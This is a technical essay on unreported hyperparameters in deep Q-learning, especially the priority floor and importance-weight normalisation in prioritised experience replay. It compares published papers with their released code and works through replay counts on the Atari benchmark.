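# Hidden hyperparameters and the reproducibility of deep Q-learning results

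## How a deep Q-learning agent learns and which settings go unreported

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. A neural network estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The method became prominent in 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which reached human-level scores on many Atari video games by learning from the screen image and the score. Researchers have built on DQN since then, and they usually report how much a new method improves on the scores of DQN or one of its successors.

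Those gains are hard to check because a deep Q-learning agent has many hyperparameters, the numbers and switches that people set before training, and published descriptions often leave some out. When OpenAI (2017) released its own versions of DQN and three variants, it warned that "many papers don't report all the required tricks". Even missing settings that seem minor can change how an agent learns. These include a small constant that keeps old experience in use, the scaling of certain weights, the rate at which random actions are phased out, and a constant in the optimiser's denominator.

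### The value estimate and its error

The network approximates the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in DQN, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward received immediately.

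One step of experience, a transition, consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Once the agent has reached s′ it can improve on its earlier guess, because it now has a real reward in hand and only the rest is still an estimate. The gap between the improved figure and the old one is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ · max_a′ Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

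The first two terms make up the target. Suppose the network's estimate of the action's value is 2, the agent received a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 and the TD error is 1.97. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to move Q(s, a) part of the way towards 3.97. If the transition ended the episode, there is no next state to value, so the target is just r.

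The subscript in Q_target refers to the target network, a frozen copy of the main network that the training code refreshes only occasionally. DQN computes targets with this copy because if one network supplied both the estimate and the target, every update would also move the target. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines six extensions of DQN into one agent of the same name and refreshes the copy every 32,000 video frames. In one of the six, Double DQN, the main network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value. This counters a tendency to overestimate, since the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

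### One training loop

A DQN agent keeps its last million transitions in a replay buffer and samples them at random to learn from. If it learned from each transition as it arrived and then discarded it, successive training examples would be too similar, and a rare success would be used only once.

The agent first plays at random for 50,000 steps to put some experience in the buffer before learning starts. Then, at each step, the network takes in the last four screen images, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, and returns one value for each action. The agent acts at random with a small probability, called the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The game repeats that action for four video frames and returns a reward, which the training code clips to between −1 and 1. The code stores the new transition in the buffer, replacing the oldest one once the buffer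 is full. After every fourth agent step, it draws 32 transitions (a minibatch), computes their TD errors and updates the network once.

These figures determine how often the agent reuses each transition. A transition stays in the buffer for a million agent steps, during which the code makes 250,000 updates with 32 draws each. That is eight million draws over a million transitions, or an average of eight replays per transition. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) gives the same number for DQN.

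Even this basic loop is easy to get wrong from the original paper. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt DQN and compared their version with DeepMind's released code. The paper's pseudocode suggests an update after every agent step, but the code updates after every fourth. Anyone who followed the pseudocode exactly would replay each transition 32 times on average, which changes the experiment and makes it much slower to run.

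### Three formulas and three epsilons

Plain DQN draws from the buffer uniformly. Prioritised replay, the method that Schaul and colleagues introduced, draws more often the transitions with large TD errors, on the reasoning that the network has more to learn from them. Each transition i carries a priority p_i, and the chance of drawing it is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where the sum runs over every transition k in the buffer. The priority exponent α controls how strongly the sampling favours high priorities; at α = 0 it is uniform again. In the proportional version of the method, p_i = |δ_i| + ε_p. Here δ_i is the TD error from the last time the code replayed the transition, and ε_p, the priority floor, gives a transition with zero error some chance of returning. A new transition has no recorded error yet, so it enters with the highest priority seen so far.

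Uneven sampling skews the average from which the network learns, and importance weights compensate for this:

w_i = (N · P(i))^(−β)

N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and the exponent β controls how fully the weights correct for uneven sampling. A transition sampled at the uniform rate of 1/N has a weight of 1. One sampled four times as often has a weight of 1/4 under full correction (β = 1) and 1/2 at β = 0.5. The code multiplies the transition's TD error by this weight before updating the network. Schaul and colleagues also divide every weight by the largest one, so that the weights never enlarge an update.

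The remaining formula converts a gradient, the direction in which a parameter should move to reduce the error, into an actual change. DQN used an optimiser called RMSProp for this. Rainbow and many later agents use Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built on two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

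Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects them at update number t by computing m̂ = m / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^t). The parameter θ then changes as follows:

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε_A)

The learning rate is η, and ε_A is Adam's epsilon. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε_A = 10⁻⁸. They write the learning rate as α, which is unrelated to the priority exponent α, and their β₁ and β₂ are unrelated to the correction exponent β.

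The most confusing symbol is ε, which the literature uses for the priority floor, Adam's constant and the exploration rate, often within a single paper. Schaul and colleagues use it for the floor when they define priorities and for the share of random actions when they describe evaluation. The main settings table in Hessel and colleagues lists an "Exploration ε" of 0 and an "Adam ε" of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a few rows apart. Subscripts remove the ambiguity, with ε_p for the priority floor, ε_A for Adam's constant and ε_x for the exploration rate. Before copying a line such as "epsilon = 0.01" from a configuration file, a reader should check which of the three it sets.

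### The Atari benchmark and its units

Most of the evidence on DQN and its descendants comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software interface to hundreds of games on an emulated Atari 2600 console. The published DQN results cover 49 of these games, and a set of 57 later became standard.

Researchers measure the length of training in two units. A frame is one image from the emulator. An agent step is one decision, and each chosen action is held for four frames. The standard run of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million agent steps, or about 38 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Atari 100k, a newer benchmark for fast learners, covers 26 games and is named for its 100,000 agent steps, which equal 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The standard run is 500 times as long as this, but it appears to be 2,000 times as long if 200 million frames are compared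 directly with 100,000 steps.

Specialists also make mistakes when converting frames to other units. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, complain of "frustratingly confusing nomenclature" in a footnote that equates 200 million frames with 500,000 agent actions, when the correct number is 50 million. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, wrongly puts the same 200 million frames at 38 hours of play. A unit error in a training schedule, unlike one in a footnote, changes the experiment. For example, Roderick and colleagues report that DQN's training begins with 50,000 steps of random play, while Hessel and colleagues report 200,000 frames. The two figures agree because each step covers four frames, but a replicator who mistook the second for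 agent steps would start learning after four times as many steps as intended.

Raw scores mean little across games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

100% × (agent − random) / |human − random|

where "random" is the score of random play and "human" that of a human reference player. In the tables of Schaul and colleagues, random play earns 1.6 points on Breakout, the human 27.9 and a Double DQN agent 368.9, which makes 1,397%. The same method reaches 14% on Alien. With a spread like that, a handful of games can dominate the mean; Schaul and colleagues warn that Video Pinball alone does so in their results. The median avoids the problem but depends only on whichever games fall in the middle. Recent work often prefers the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages what remains. With 26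 games and five runs of each, about 65 of the 130 scores count.

Several runs are necessary because training depends partly on chance. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines the network's initial parameters, the exploratory actions and the draws from the buffer. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can reach very different scores. Schaul and colleagues trained agents from eight random initialisations on a selection of games and called the variability between runs substantial, but their scores for the full set of 57 games come from a single run per game. Obando-Ceron and colleagues used five seeds throughout and reported the IQM with 95% confidence intervals. A modest gain on one game in a single-run table may be entirely due to chance.

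### Four ways for a setting to go missing

A hidden hyperparameter is a setting that affects results but that a reader cannot recover from the paper. Roderick and colleagues attribute these omissions to the size of the systems, which can have more parameters and engineering fixes than a paper can describe, so an omission need not be deliberate. Settings are left out in different ways, and a replicator has to look for them in different places.

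Some settings are never reported. Hessel and colleagues were more thorough than most and listed 28 settings in three tables. Rainbow uses prioritised replay, but neither its formula for priorities nor the tables include a minimum priority, and the paper gives no way to tell whether the code used one.

Papers mention other settings without giving their values. In the paper that introduced prioritised replay, Schaul and colleagues describe ε_p as "a small positive constant" and explain its purpose. Their tables of tested and chosen values include α, β and the learning rate but not ε_p, and their pseudocode sets the new priority to |δ| without adding ε_p. A reader could therefore justify using 10⁻⁶, 0.01 or zero.

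Publishing a setting's value is not always enough, because programmers may interpret it differently. The DQN paper reports that it helped to clip the error term to between −1 and 1, which OpenAI points out can mean two things. Suppose a transition has a TD error of 3. A programmer who clips the error inside the objective replaces the 3 with a 1 before squaring it. The squared error then stays at 1 under any small change in the parameters, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from the transitions it predicted worst. A programmer who instead clips the error where it appears as a multiplier in the gradient gets an update of limited size in the right direction. This second version is correct, but OpenAI found the first in at least one DQN implementation. Adam's epsilon can be misapplied in a similar way. Kingma and Ba also give a faster order of computation that adds epsilon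 to √v, the square root of the uncorrected average, instead of to √v̂, so the same value has a different effect.

Finally, a setting may come from a software library whose default the researchers never changed and perhaps never noticed. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.optimizers.Adam* sets ε_A to 10⁻⁷ by default, ten times the value that Kingma and Ba suggest. Rainbow's ε_A is 1,500 times TensorFlow's default. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) observes that reinforcement learning uses larger values than supervised learning. If a paper says only that it used Adam, readers can't tell which of these values it used.

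Default settings can even change the task an agent trains on. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the software can treat the loss of one life as the end of an episode, as DQN did during training. Roderick and colleagues compared training with and without this rule. The agent trained with it did significantly better throughout training on Seaquest, while on Breakout it mainly learned faster and more steadily. Castro reports that the option is off by default in two popular libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on in two others, CleanRL and StableBaselines3, so two groups can both run DQN "with default settings" and train their agents on different tasks.

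### What it means to reproduce a result

The program that produced the published scores used a specific value for each of these settings. Whether omitting those values from the paper causes problems depends on what a replicator is trying to do, and "reproduce" can refer to at least three activities.

One way to check a published result is to rerun the original code. The code includes hidden settings, so the run uses the right values even if nobody knows what they are. A rerun is therefore a good way to check whether the reported numbers are real, but it doesn't show what produced them. If a gain was due to ε_A and not to the new method, the rerun will show the same gain. Hidden settings can still affect a rerun, because some depend on the machine or the version of a library. For example, Rainbow explores using random noise inside its network, and Hessel and colleagues warn in a footnote that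 generating this noise on a GPU can be unreliable. They add that on a CPU, it may help to lower the noise setting from 0.5 to 0.1.

Hidden settings prevent reliable reimplementation of a method from its paper, because the replicator has to guess them. Even with the original code to consult, Roderick and colleagues did not match every published score. Their agent averaged 339 on Breakout against the published 401, and 6,309 on Seaquest against 5,286. They attribute the differences to the optimiser and learning rate. Without the code, a score below the published one is very hard to interpret, because it could come from a wrong guess or a programming error. Such errors are common. OpenAI looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found subtle bugs in six. It advises fixing bugs before tuning, because someone who tunes a faulty program will probably settle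 on values that compensate for the fault.

The third activity is to test the claim under new conditions, such as other games or a longer run. This matters most to anyone who wants to use the method, and even a fully reported setting can mislead them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two agents for both 100,000 agent steps and 40 million frames. For one of them, a version of Rainbow tuned for short training, the ranking of the best values of ε_A switched between the two lengths. Testers can retune the setting for new conditions only if they know about it. Otherwise they will carry over the old value without noticing, and if the method then performs poorly, they can't tell whether the idea failed to transfer or only the value did.

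## The priority floor and how often a transition is replayed

Prioritised replay relies on recorded TD errors, which go out of date because the code recomputes a transition's error and updates its priority only when it draws that transition. Without a priority floor, a transition with a recorded error of zero would never be drawn again, even if its true error had since become large. The floor, ε_p, gives the transition some chance of being drawn, and that chance depends on the floor's size and its position in the formula. Within the range of values that programmers use, a transition with zero recorded error may be replayed two or three more times or, almost certainly, not at all.

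### How a zero error becomes permanent

Suppose an agent has not yet found any reward, and its network values every nearby state at zero. A transition from s to s′ then has a reward, target and TD error of zero. Later the agent discovers that s′ leads to a reward, and the estimated value of s′ rises to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true error of the old transition is now 0.99, which makes it well worth replaying, but its recorded error is still zero.

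Schaul and colleagues encountered this in a toy task, a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. Their simplest agent always replayed the transition with the largest recorded error. They note that this agent needs to start with random or optimistic value estimates. If the estimates all start at zero, unrewarded transitions go to the bottom of the queue, and the agent does not return to them until the errors on the other transitions have shrunk below numerical precision.

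In a DQN agent, the target network adds to the problem. Each refresh changes the targets for the whole buffer but leaves the stored priorities unchanged. At Rainbow's rate of one refresh every 8,000 agent steps, a transition in a buffer of a million goes through 125 refreshes before it is overwritten. In an appendix, Schaul and colleagues suggest a "staleness bonus", which would raise a transition's priority the longer it went without a replay, and by more after a target refresh. The algorithm they give for their Atari agent does not include it.

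It is debatable how much a lost transition matters. The network shares its parameters across states, so it can learn the value of s from similar transitions. The agent may also pass through s again and store a new copy at the highest priority. But neither helps much when reward is rare and the buffer holds only one or two paths to it.

A floor also matters statistically, because no importance weight can make up for a sampling probability of zero, and without a floor the largest weight in the buffer has no upper limit. The derivation in *Large Batch Experience Replay* (Lahire, Geist and Rachelson, 2022) allows any sampling distribution that gives every item in the buffer a non-zero chance. Yet the paper describes the added constant in prioritised replay as a "non-negative" hyperparameter, which would allow zero.

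### Where the constant goes

Schaul and colleagues are stricter in their text, where every priority must be positive, a condition that their pseudocode can break because it lacks the constant. The text puts the constant inside the exponent, which gives a transition the sampling weight

(|δ| + ε_p)^α

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, describe the same method with the constant outside:

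|δ|^α + ε_p

Raising a small number to a power below 1 makes it much bigger, so it matters whether the constant is added before or after the exponent α is applied. With α = 0.6, adding 10⁻⁶ before gives a zero-error transition a weight of about 0.00025, which is 250 times the weight it would get from adding the constant after.

A programmer can also clip the error from below instead of adding to it. Every transition with an error under some cutoff c then gets the same weight:

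max(|δ|, c)^α

With c = 1 this becomes max(|δ|^α, 1), the form that Fujimoto and colleagues recommend.

The remaining option leaves the priorities alone and lets a small share u of the draws ignore them:

P(i) = (1 − u) · |δ_i|^α / Σ_k |δ_k|^α + u / N

Schaul and colleagues mention a related method in their appendix, in which some transitions in a minibatch are sampled using one priority measure and the rest using another. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, has separate settings for the uniform, prioritised and recent shares of its replay. These settings confused at least one user, who asked on GitHub which of them had produced the better performance that the Dreamer paper's appendix attributes to prioritised replay. The configuration had the uniform share at 1.0 and the prioritised share at 0.

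DeepMind's *DQN Zoo* (2020) is a natural place to look for the form the original researchers had in mind, because its reference agents include one with prioritised replay and one of its two authors, John Quan, also co-wrote the 2015 paper. Its README doesn't mention a floor or a uniform share, but it refers readers to replay.py for everything to do with replay, so a replicator should read that file before choosing a form.

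### Counting the replays

A worked example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, eight million draws occur during each transition's life, and α = 0.6. Assume also that the sampling weights, p^α, average 0.2 across the buffer, a round number chosen for illustration. The average transition is replayed eight times, so a transition with priority p is replayed 8 × p^α / 0.2, or 40 × p^α, times. A new transition that enters with a priority of 1 would be replayed 40 times if its priority never changed. It waits about 25,000 agent steps on average for its first replay.

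A transition with a stored error of zero can be replayed only because of the priority floor. The last column of the table gives the chance that it is replayed at least once more. This is the most important figure when the stored error is out of date, because a single replay updates it.

| Floor | Setting | Sampling weight at zero error | Expected replays | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
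| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant inside the exponent | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| Constant inside the exponent | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00025 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Constant inside the exponent | 0.01 | 0.063 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Constant outside the exponent | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| Constant outside the exponent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Clip from below | 0.01 | 0.063 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Uniform share of draws | 0.001 | – | 0.008 | 0.8% |
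| Uniform share of draws | 0.1 | – | 0.8 | 55% |

If 100,000 transitions in the buffer had a recorded error of zero, they would be replayed about 1,000 times in total with a constant of 10⁻⁶ added before the exponent is applied, and four times with the same constant added afterwards. With a constant of 0.01 added before the exponent, they would be replayed about 250,000 times, or about 3% of all draws. These figures assume an average weight of 0.2, although a constant of 0.01 would raise that average by a few per cent.

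A large floor also affects transitions with small errors, which are more common than exact zeros because a neural network rarely matches its target exactly. If the constant is added before the exponent is applied, a transition with an error of 0.001 gets about 0.6 replays when the constant is 10⁻⁶ and 2.7 when it is 0.01. The smaller constant barely changes the transition's priority. The larger one makes it almost equal to that of a transition with zero error, so sampling among well-predicted transitions becomes nearly uniform.

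Schaul and colleagues also tested a version of prioritised replay that needs no constant. It ranks the transitions by recorded error and gives each a priority of 1/rank, so the last-placed transition in a buffer of a million has a priority of one millionth, whether its error is zero or just small. With the exponent of 0.7 that they chose for this version, that transition is still replayed about 2.4 times during its life, close to the 2.5 times for a constant of 0.01 in the proportional version. A replicator who compares the ranked version with the proportional one and sets the constant to 10⁻⁶ is therefore also comparing a high floor with a very low one. Schaul and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly and suspected that clipping rewards and TD errors was the reason. Without the value of their constant, we can't tell how far apart the floors were in that comparison.

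### Why a floor of 1 can make sense

A floor of 1 is far larger than constants of 10⁻⁶. The argument for it comes from a theorem about loss functions. A loss function turns a TD error, δ, into a penalty, and the size of its gradient determines how strongly an update changes the network's estimate. The gradient's magnitude is |δ| under squared error, ½δ², and 1 under absolute error, |δ|, for any nonzero error. The Huber loss, the usual choice for DQN, is quadratic up to a threshold (normally 1) and linear beyond it, so its gradient grows with the error until it reaches a magnitude of 1 and then stays there.

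Fujimoto and colleagues prove that prioritised sampling with one loss has the same average effect as uniform sampling with another. Let λ be the average sampling weight in the buffer, the quantity assumed to be 0.2 above. If L is the loss under prioritised sampling, the matching loss L_u under uniform sampling satisfies

∇L_u(δ_i) = (p_i^α / λ) · ∇L(δ_i)

for every transition i. The proof is short. Under uniform sampling, the expected gradient is the sum of the right-hand side over all N transitions, divided by N. Since N · λ is the sum of all the sampling weights, each ∇L(δ_i) ends up multiplied by p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, which is P(i), its probability under prioritised sampling. In other words, drawing a transition twice as often is equivalent, on average, to doubling its push.

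In the simplest case, the loss is absolute error and each transition's priority is |δ|. Each draw contributes a gradient of size 1 with respect to the predicted value, and the number of draws is proportional to |δ|. The average gradient size is therefore also proportional to |δ|, as it is with squared error under uniform sampling.

With squared error, ordinary prioritised replay overshoots. The push is already proportional to the error, prioritised sampling multiplies it by |δ|^α, and the importance weight takes back a factor of |δ|^(αβ). The outcome is the same, on average, as uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

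|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

This result treats the recorded errors as current and the added constant as zero. At the starting values that Schaul and colleagues chose, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the power is 2.36, and it falls to 2 only when β reaches 1 at the end of training. The mean of the targets minimises squared error, but a higher power pulls the estimate towards outliers. Suppose the same action in the same state yields a target of 0 nine times and a target of 1 once. Minimising squared error gives an estimate of 0.1, while using a power of 2.36 gives about 0.17.

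The Huber loss has the same flaw below its threshold, where it is quadratic. A priority floor of 1 removes the flaw by giving all transitions with errors under 1 equal priority, so they are sampled uniformly and the power stays at 2. Above the threshold, the gradient has constant magnitude and the priority grows as |δ|^α, so the power is 1 + α, which is at most 2 when α is at most 1. The floor must equal the Huber threshold so that prioritization begins where the loss stops being quadratic.

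Fujimoto and colleagues call this scheme Loss-Adjusted Prioritised replay (LAP). It uses no importance weights, because it is no longer pulled towards outliers. A second method, the Prioritised Approximation Loss (PAL), samples uniformly and builds the whole effect of LAP into the loss. Prioritised sampling is still useful because it can reduce noise. They show that among all combinations of loss and priority with the same average gradient, absolute error with matching priorities has the lowest variance, since every update then has the same size.

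Besides bringing back neglected transitions, the floor in LAP sets the error below which all transitions have the same priority.

### The values in the code

Applying the formula in LAP's main text to Atari does not reproduce the agent behind the published Atari scores. In the code that Fujimoto and colleagues released, the floor is 1 only for robot-control tasks. For Atari games, the code sets both the floor and the Huber threshold to 0.01 because errors during Atari training are smaller. Most of them would fall below a floor of 1, making sampling close to uniform.

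The following table compares those settings with the defaults in PFRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library. TD3 is the robot-control algorithm to which Fujimoto and colleagues added prioritised replay.

| Code | Agent | Form of the floor | Value | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRL | Library default | Constant inside the exponent | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Double DQN with ordinary prioritised replay | Constant inside the exponent | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
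| Fujimoto and colleagues | TD3 with ordinary prioritised replay | None | – | 0.6 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Double DQN with LAP | Clip from below | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | TD3 with LAP | Clip from below | 1 | 0.4 |

PFRL's default constant is 100 million times the one Fujimoto and colleagues took from the Dopamine library for ordinary prioritised replay on Atari. Both programs implement "prioritised replay with α = 0.6", so a paper could accurately describe either with that phrase alone. In the worked example, a zero-error transition is replayed 2.5 times with the PFRL value and 0.00004 times with the other.

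Fujimoto and colleagues' code also differs from their written description in two places. Their formula for prioritised replay adds the constant outside the exponent, but their Atari code adds it inside. This difference is probably harmless, because with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ neither placement gives a zero-error transition a realistic chance of being replayed. The paper also lists a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ for TD3, but the code adds none.

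The Atari file can also mislead readers, because it defines the training function for ordinary prioritised replay twice. Python keeps only the later definition, which adds 10⁻¹⁰. The earlier one, apparently a leftover, clips the sampling weight at 0.0631, which is LAP's floor (0.01 raised to the power 0.6). Someone who searched the file for the floor and stopped at the first match would copy the wrong value.

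The floor is easy to overlook in other libraries too. The documentation for coax describes its epsilon as "the small regulator" and lists it as optional, so a user can train an agent without choosing a value. In RLHive's *Source code for hive.replays.prioritized_replay*, the function that stores priorities saves whatever numbers it receives, so any floor would have to come from the code that calls it. A reader who checks only the buffer could wrongly conclude that the agent has no floor.

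### The Atari result and what else changed

Fujimoto and colleagues tested LAP on ten Atari games, using Double DQN as the base agent and training for 50 million agent steps. LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of the ten. The gains below are percentage changes in raw score relative to the comparison agent, not human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Compared with | Mean gain | Median gain |
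|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | Ordinary prioritised replay | 53.38% | 24.98% |
| PAL | Ordinary prioritised replay | 4.50% | −8.96% |
| Uniform replay | Ordinary prioritised replay | −8.06% | −13.00% |
| LAP | Uniform replay | 148.16% | 24.35% |
| PAL | Uniform replay | 20.46% | 6.79% |
| Ordinary prioritised replay | Uniform replay | 37.65% | 15.24% |

The median is a better guide than the mean here. LAP's mean gain over uniform replay is six times its median gain, which suggests that one or two games account for most of the mean. The table of Atari gains also has no confidence intervals, unlike the robot-control results, which average ten trials each.

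Even taken at face value, the 25% median gain over ordinary prioritised replay can't be attributed to the floor alone, because the two agents differ in three ways. LAP has a floor of 0.01 where the other agent has a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, drops the importance weights, and lowers the Huber threshold from 1 to 0.01. The floor could plausibly explain a good part of the gain, given how many more replays it allows, but so could either of the other changes. Anyone who switches to LAP through a library faces the same ambiguity. EvoRL, for example, sets every importance weight to 1 in its LAP buffer, so the switch changes the weights along with the priorities.

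Comparing LAP with PAL is more informative about sampling than about the floor. The two have the same average gradient by design, so a difference in their scores should come from the sampling. On Atari, LAP did far better, and PAL fell behind ordinary prioritised replay in six of the ten games. On five robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, Fujimoto and colleagues found no meaningful difference between them. In Humanoid, the hardest of the five, PAL averaged 8,266 points and LAP 7,856, against 6,438 for TD3 alone and 5,629 for TD3 with ordinary prioritised replay. They conclude that on such tasks the improvement comes from the changed loss, and that uniform sampling is enough.

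One of their additional experiments comes closer to testing the floor. It compares LAP with a simpler variant that uses absolute error as its loss, sets the priority to |δ|^α with no floor, and, like LAP, has no importance weights. On Humanoid the variant averaged 6,185 points, well below LAP's 7,856. On the other four tasks the confidence intervals overlap or nearly touch. The variant lacks both the Huber loss and the floor of 1, and either difference could explain the drop on Humanoid, though Fujimoto and colleagues take the results as evidence that the Huber loss matters. Their separate ablation of PAL varies the exponent and the overall scale of the loss, but not the floor.

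Fujimoto and colleagues observe that such large gains from small changes to a loss function should make readers wary of papers that tune heavily or leave out ablations, since an unintended side effect may have produced the improvement. The same doubt applies to their own Atari comparison.

### Outdated priorities and the case for clipping from above

A floor limits the harm an outdated priority can do but does not update the priority. Lahire and colleagues argue that outdated priorities are the main fault of prioritised replay, which they describe as a "hyperparameter sensitive heuristic" that can still perform well.

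Their reasoning starts from the noise in each update. A minibatch of 32 transitions gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole buffer, and learning is faster when that estimate varies less. With importance weights that fully correct for uneven sampling, the best scheme draws each transition in proportion to the size of its gradient. Computing this for a million transitions before every update would take far too much computation, so prioritised replay in effect uses two approximations. It substitutes the TD error for the gradient, which works if the loss is squared error and the network's output is about equally sensitive to its parameters for every transition. It also uses old errors for transitions outside the current minibatch. Lahire and colleagues construct a simple case in which sampling by TD error gives noisier updates than uniform sampling does.

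To find out which approximation does more damage, the paper tests agents that each remove one of them. Gradient Experience Replay stores exact gradient sizes but lets them become outdated. Large Batch Experience Replay, or LaBER, draws a large batch uniformly, computes fresh priorities for everything in it, and selects the minibatch from it according to those priorities. LaBER improved on the base agents and on other prioritisation schemes across a range of Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

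LaBER also avoids leaving a transition at zero priority permanently, since it stores no priorities. If the large batch were four times the size of a 32-transition minibatch, the code would recompute each transition's error 32 times on average during its life in the buffer, whatever its last error was. This requires extra computation at every update.

Under the Huber loss, an error's effect on the estimate stops growing once the error reaches 1, so Lahire and colleagues replace the TD error with min(|δ|, 1) as the priority. This makes 1 the maximum, whereas LAP makes it the minimum. The recommendations conflict because they serve different aims, which makes the methods awkward to combine. Lahire and colleagues keep the importance weights, so the sampling affects only the noise in the gradient, not its average. Fujimoto and colleagues drop the weights and use the priorities to change the average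 gradient on purpose.

A program that clips TD errors to at most 1 and priorities to at least 1 gives every transition a priority of exactly 1, so it samples uniformly. This can easily happen by accident, because some programs already clip the errors. Schaul and colleagues report that their agents clip TD errors to between −1 and 1, and PFRL by default clips errors to between 0 and 1 before it computes priorities. If a PFRL user tries to imitate LAP by setting the added constant to 1, the sampling weights all fall between 1 and 1.52, and the agent hardly prioritises anything. Training would still run without an error message, and the scores might look like evidence that prioritised replay does not help.

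### Testing the floor by itself

Neither Schaul and colleagues nor Fujimoto and colleagues report an experiment that varies only the floor. When Fujimoto and colleagues tuned LAP, they tried different values of α on one robot-control task and one Atari game but kept the floor equal to the Huber threshold.

A direct test would fix the loss, the importance-weight settings and α, vary ε_p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 (added before the exponent is applied), and record how many times the agent replays each transition. Raising ε_p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ should change little, since a zero-error transition has at most a 1% chance of another replay at either value. Any effect on scores should appear as ε_p approaches 0.01 and be strongest in games with rare rewards, where early transitions are most likely to have a recorded error near zero.

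## How importance weights are normalised and what that does to the step size

Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often than they occurred in play, which can skew the network's value estimates towards outliers. Importance weights correct this skew partly at β = 0.4 and fully at β = 1.

The weights also affect the size of each update. Most programs divide every weight by the largest one, but descriptions of the method often don't specify whether this is the largest in the minibatch or in the whole buffer. If it is the largest in the whole buffer, a single transition at the priority floor can shrink almost every update by a factor of a thousand or more.

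### Why programs divide by the largest weight

A transition that the code rarely draws gets a very large importance weight. In the worked example from the previous section, where sampling weights average 0.2, a transition with a recorded error of zero and a floor of 10⁻⁶ has a sampling weight of 0.00025. The code draws it at about 1/800 of the uniform rate, so its importance weight under full correction is about 800. If its true error has since grown to 1, one draw produces a gradient about 800 times as large as the same error would under uniform replay.

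Schaul and colleagues divide by the largest weight to rule out such updates, and they report that this worked better in practice. But it also makes ordinary updates smaller. Without the division, the average weight across draws is exactly 1 at β = 1, because each transition's probability cancels against its weight:

Σ_i P(i) · 1 / (N · P(i)) = 1

If the largest weight in the buffer is 800 and the code divides everything by it, the average falls to 1/800.

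*One Pass ImageNet* (2021), which applies prioritised replay to image classification, keeps the weights in range differently, by rescaling them in each minibatch so that their mean is 1. This keeps the average size of the updates steady, and no weight in a minibatch of 32 can exceed 32. Fujimoto and colleagues' LAP method avoids the problem because it has no importance weights.

### Minibatch or buffer

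The original paper contains hints of both a maximum over the buffer and a maximum over the minibatch. Schaul and colleagues' pseudocode computes each weight immediately after drawing the transition, before the rest of the minibatch is drawn, which suggests a maximum over the buffer. But finding that maximum requires the smallest priority among a million transitions, and their notes on the proportional version describe only a sum tree, which can't supply that priority.

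Later papers have not settled which transitions the maximum covers. *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) states that it covers every experience in the buffer. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives the weights only up to a constant of proportionality, so their scale is unspecified. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by "max_j w_j" without specifying which transitions j covers.

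Programmers have had to choose whether to normalise by the largest importance weight in the minibatch or in the whole buffer, and their choices differ. PFRL uses the minibatch by default but also offers the whole buffer or no normalisation. Tianshou also uses the minibatch. RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, and labml's annotated *Prioritized Experience Replay Buffer* use the whole buffer. Both keep a second tree whose root holds the smallest sampling weight currently stored. This minimum can rise when new data overwrites the transition responsible for it or a replay raises that transition's priority. Neither buffer sets a minimum priority itself. RLlib's stops with an error if it receives a priority of zero, while labml's has no such check and would raise zero to a negative power.

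| Code | Scope by default | Alternatives | How β changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFRL | Minibatch | Buffer, or no normalisation | Rises to 1 over 200,000 minibatches |
| Tianshou | Minibatch | A switch that turns off the minibatch step | Constant unless the user's program resets it |
| Ray's RLlib | Buffer | None | The calling program supplies it at each draw |
| labml's *Prioritized Experience Replay Buffer* | Buffer | None | The calling program supplies it at each draw |

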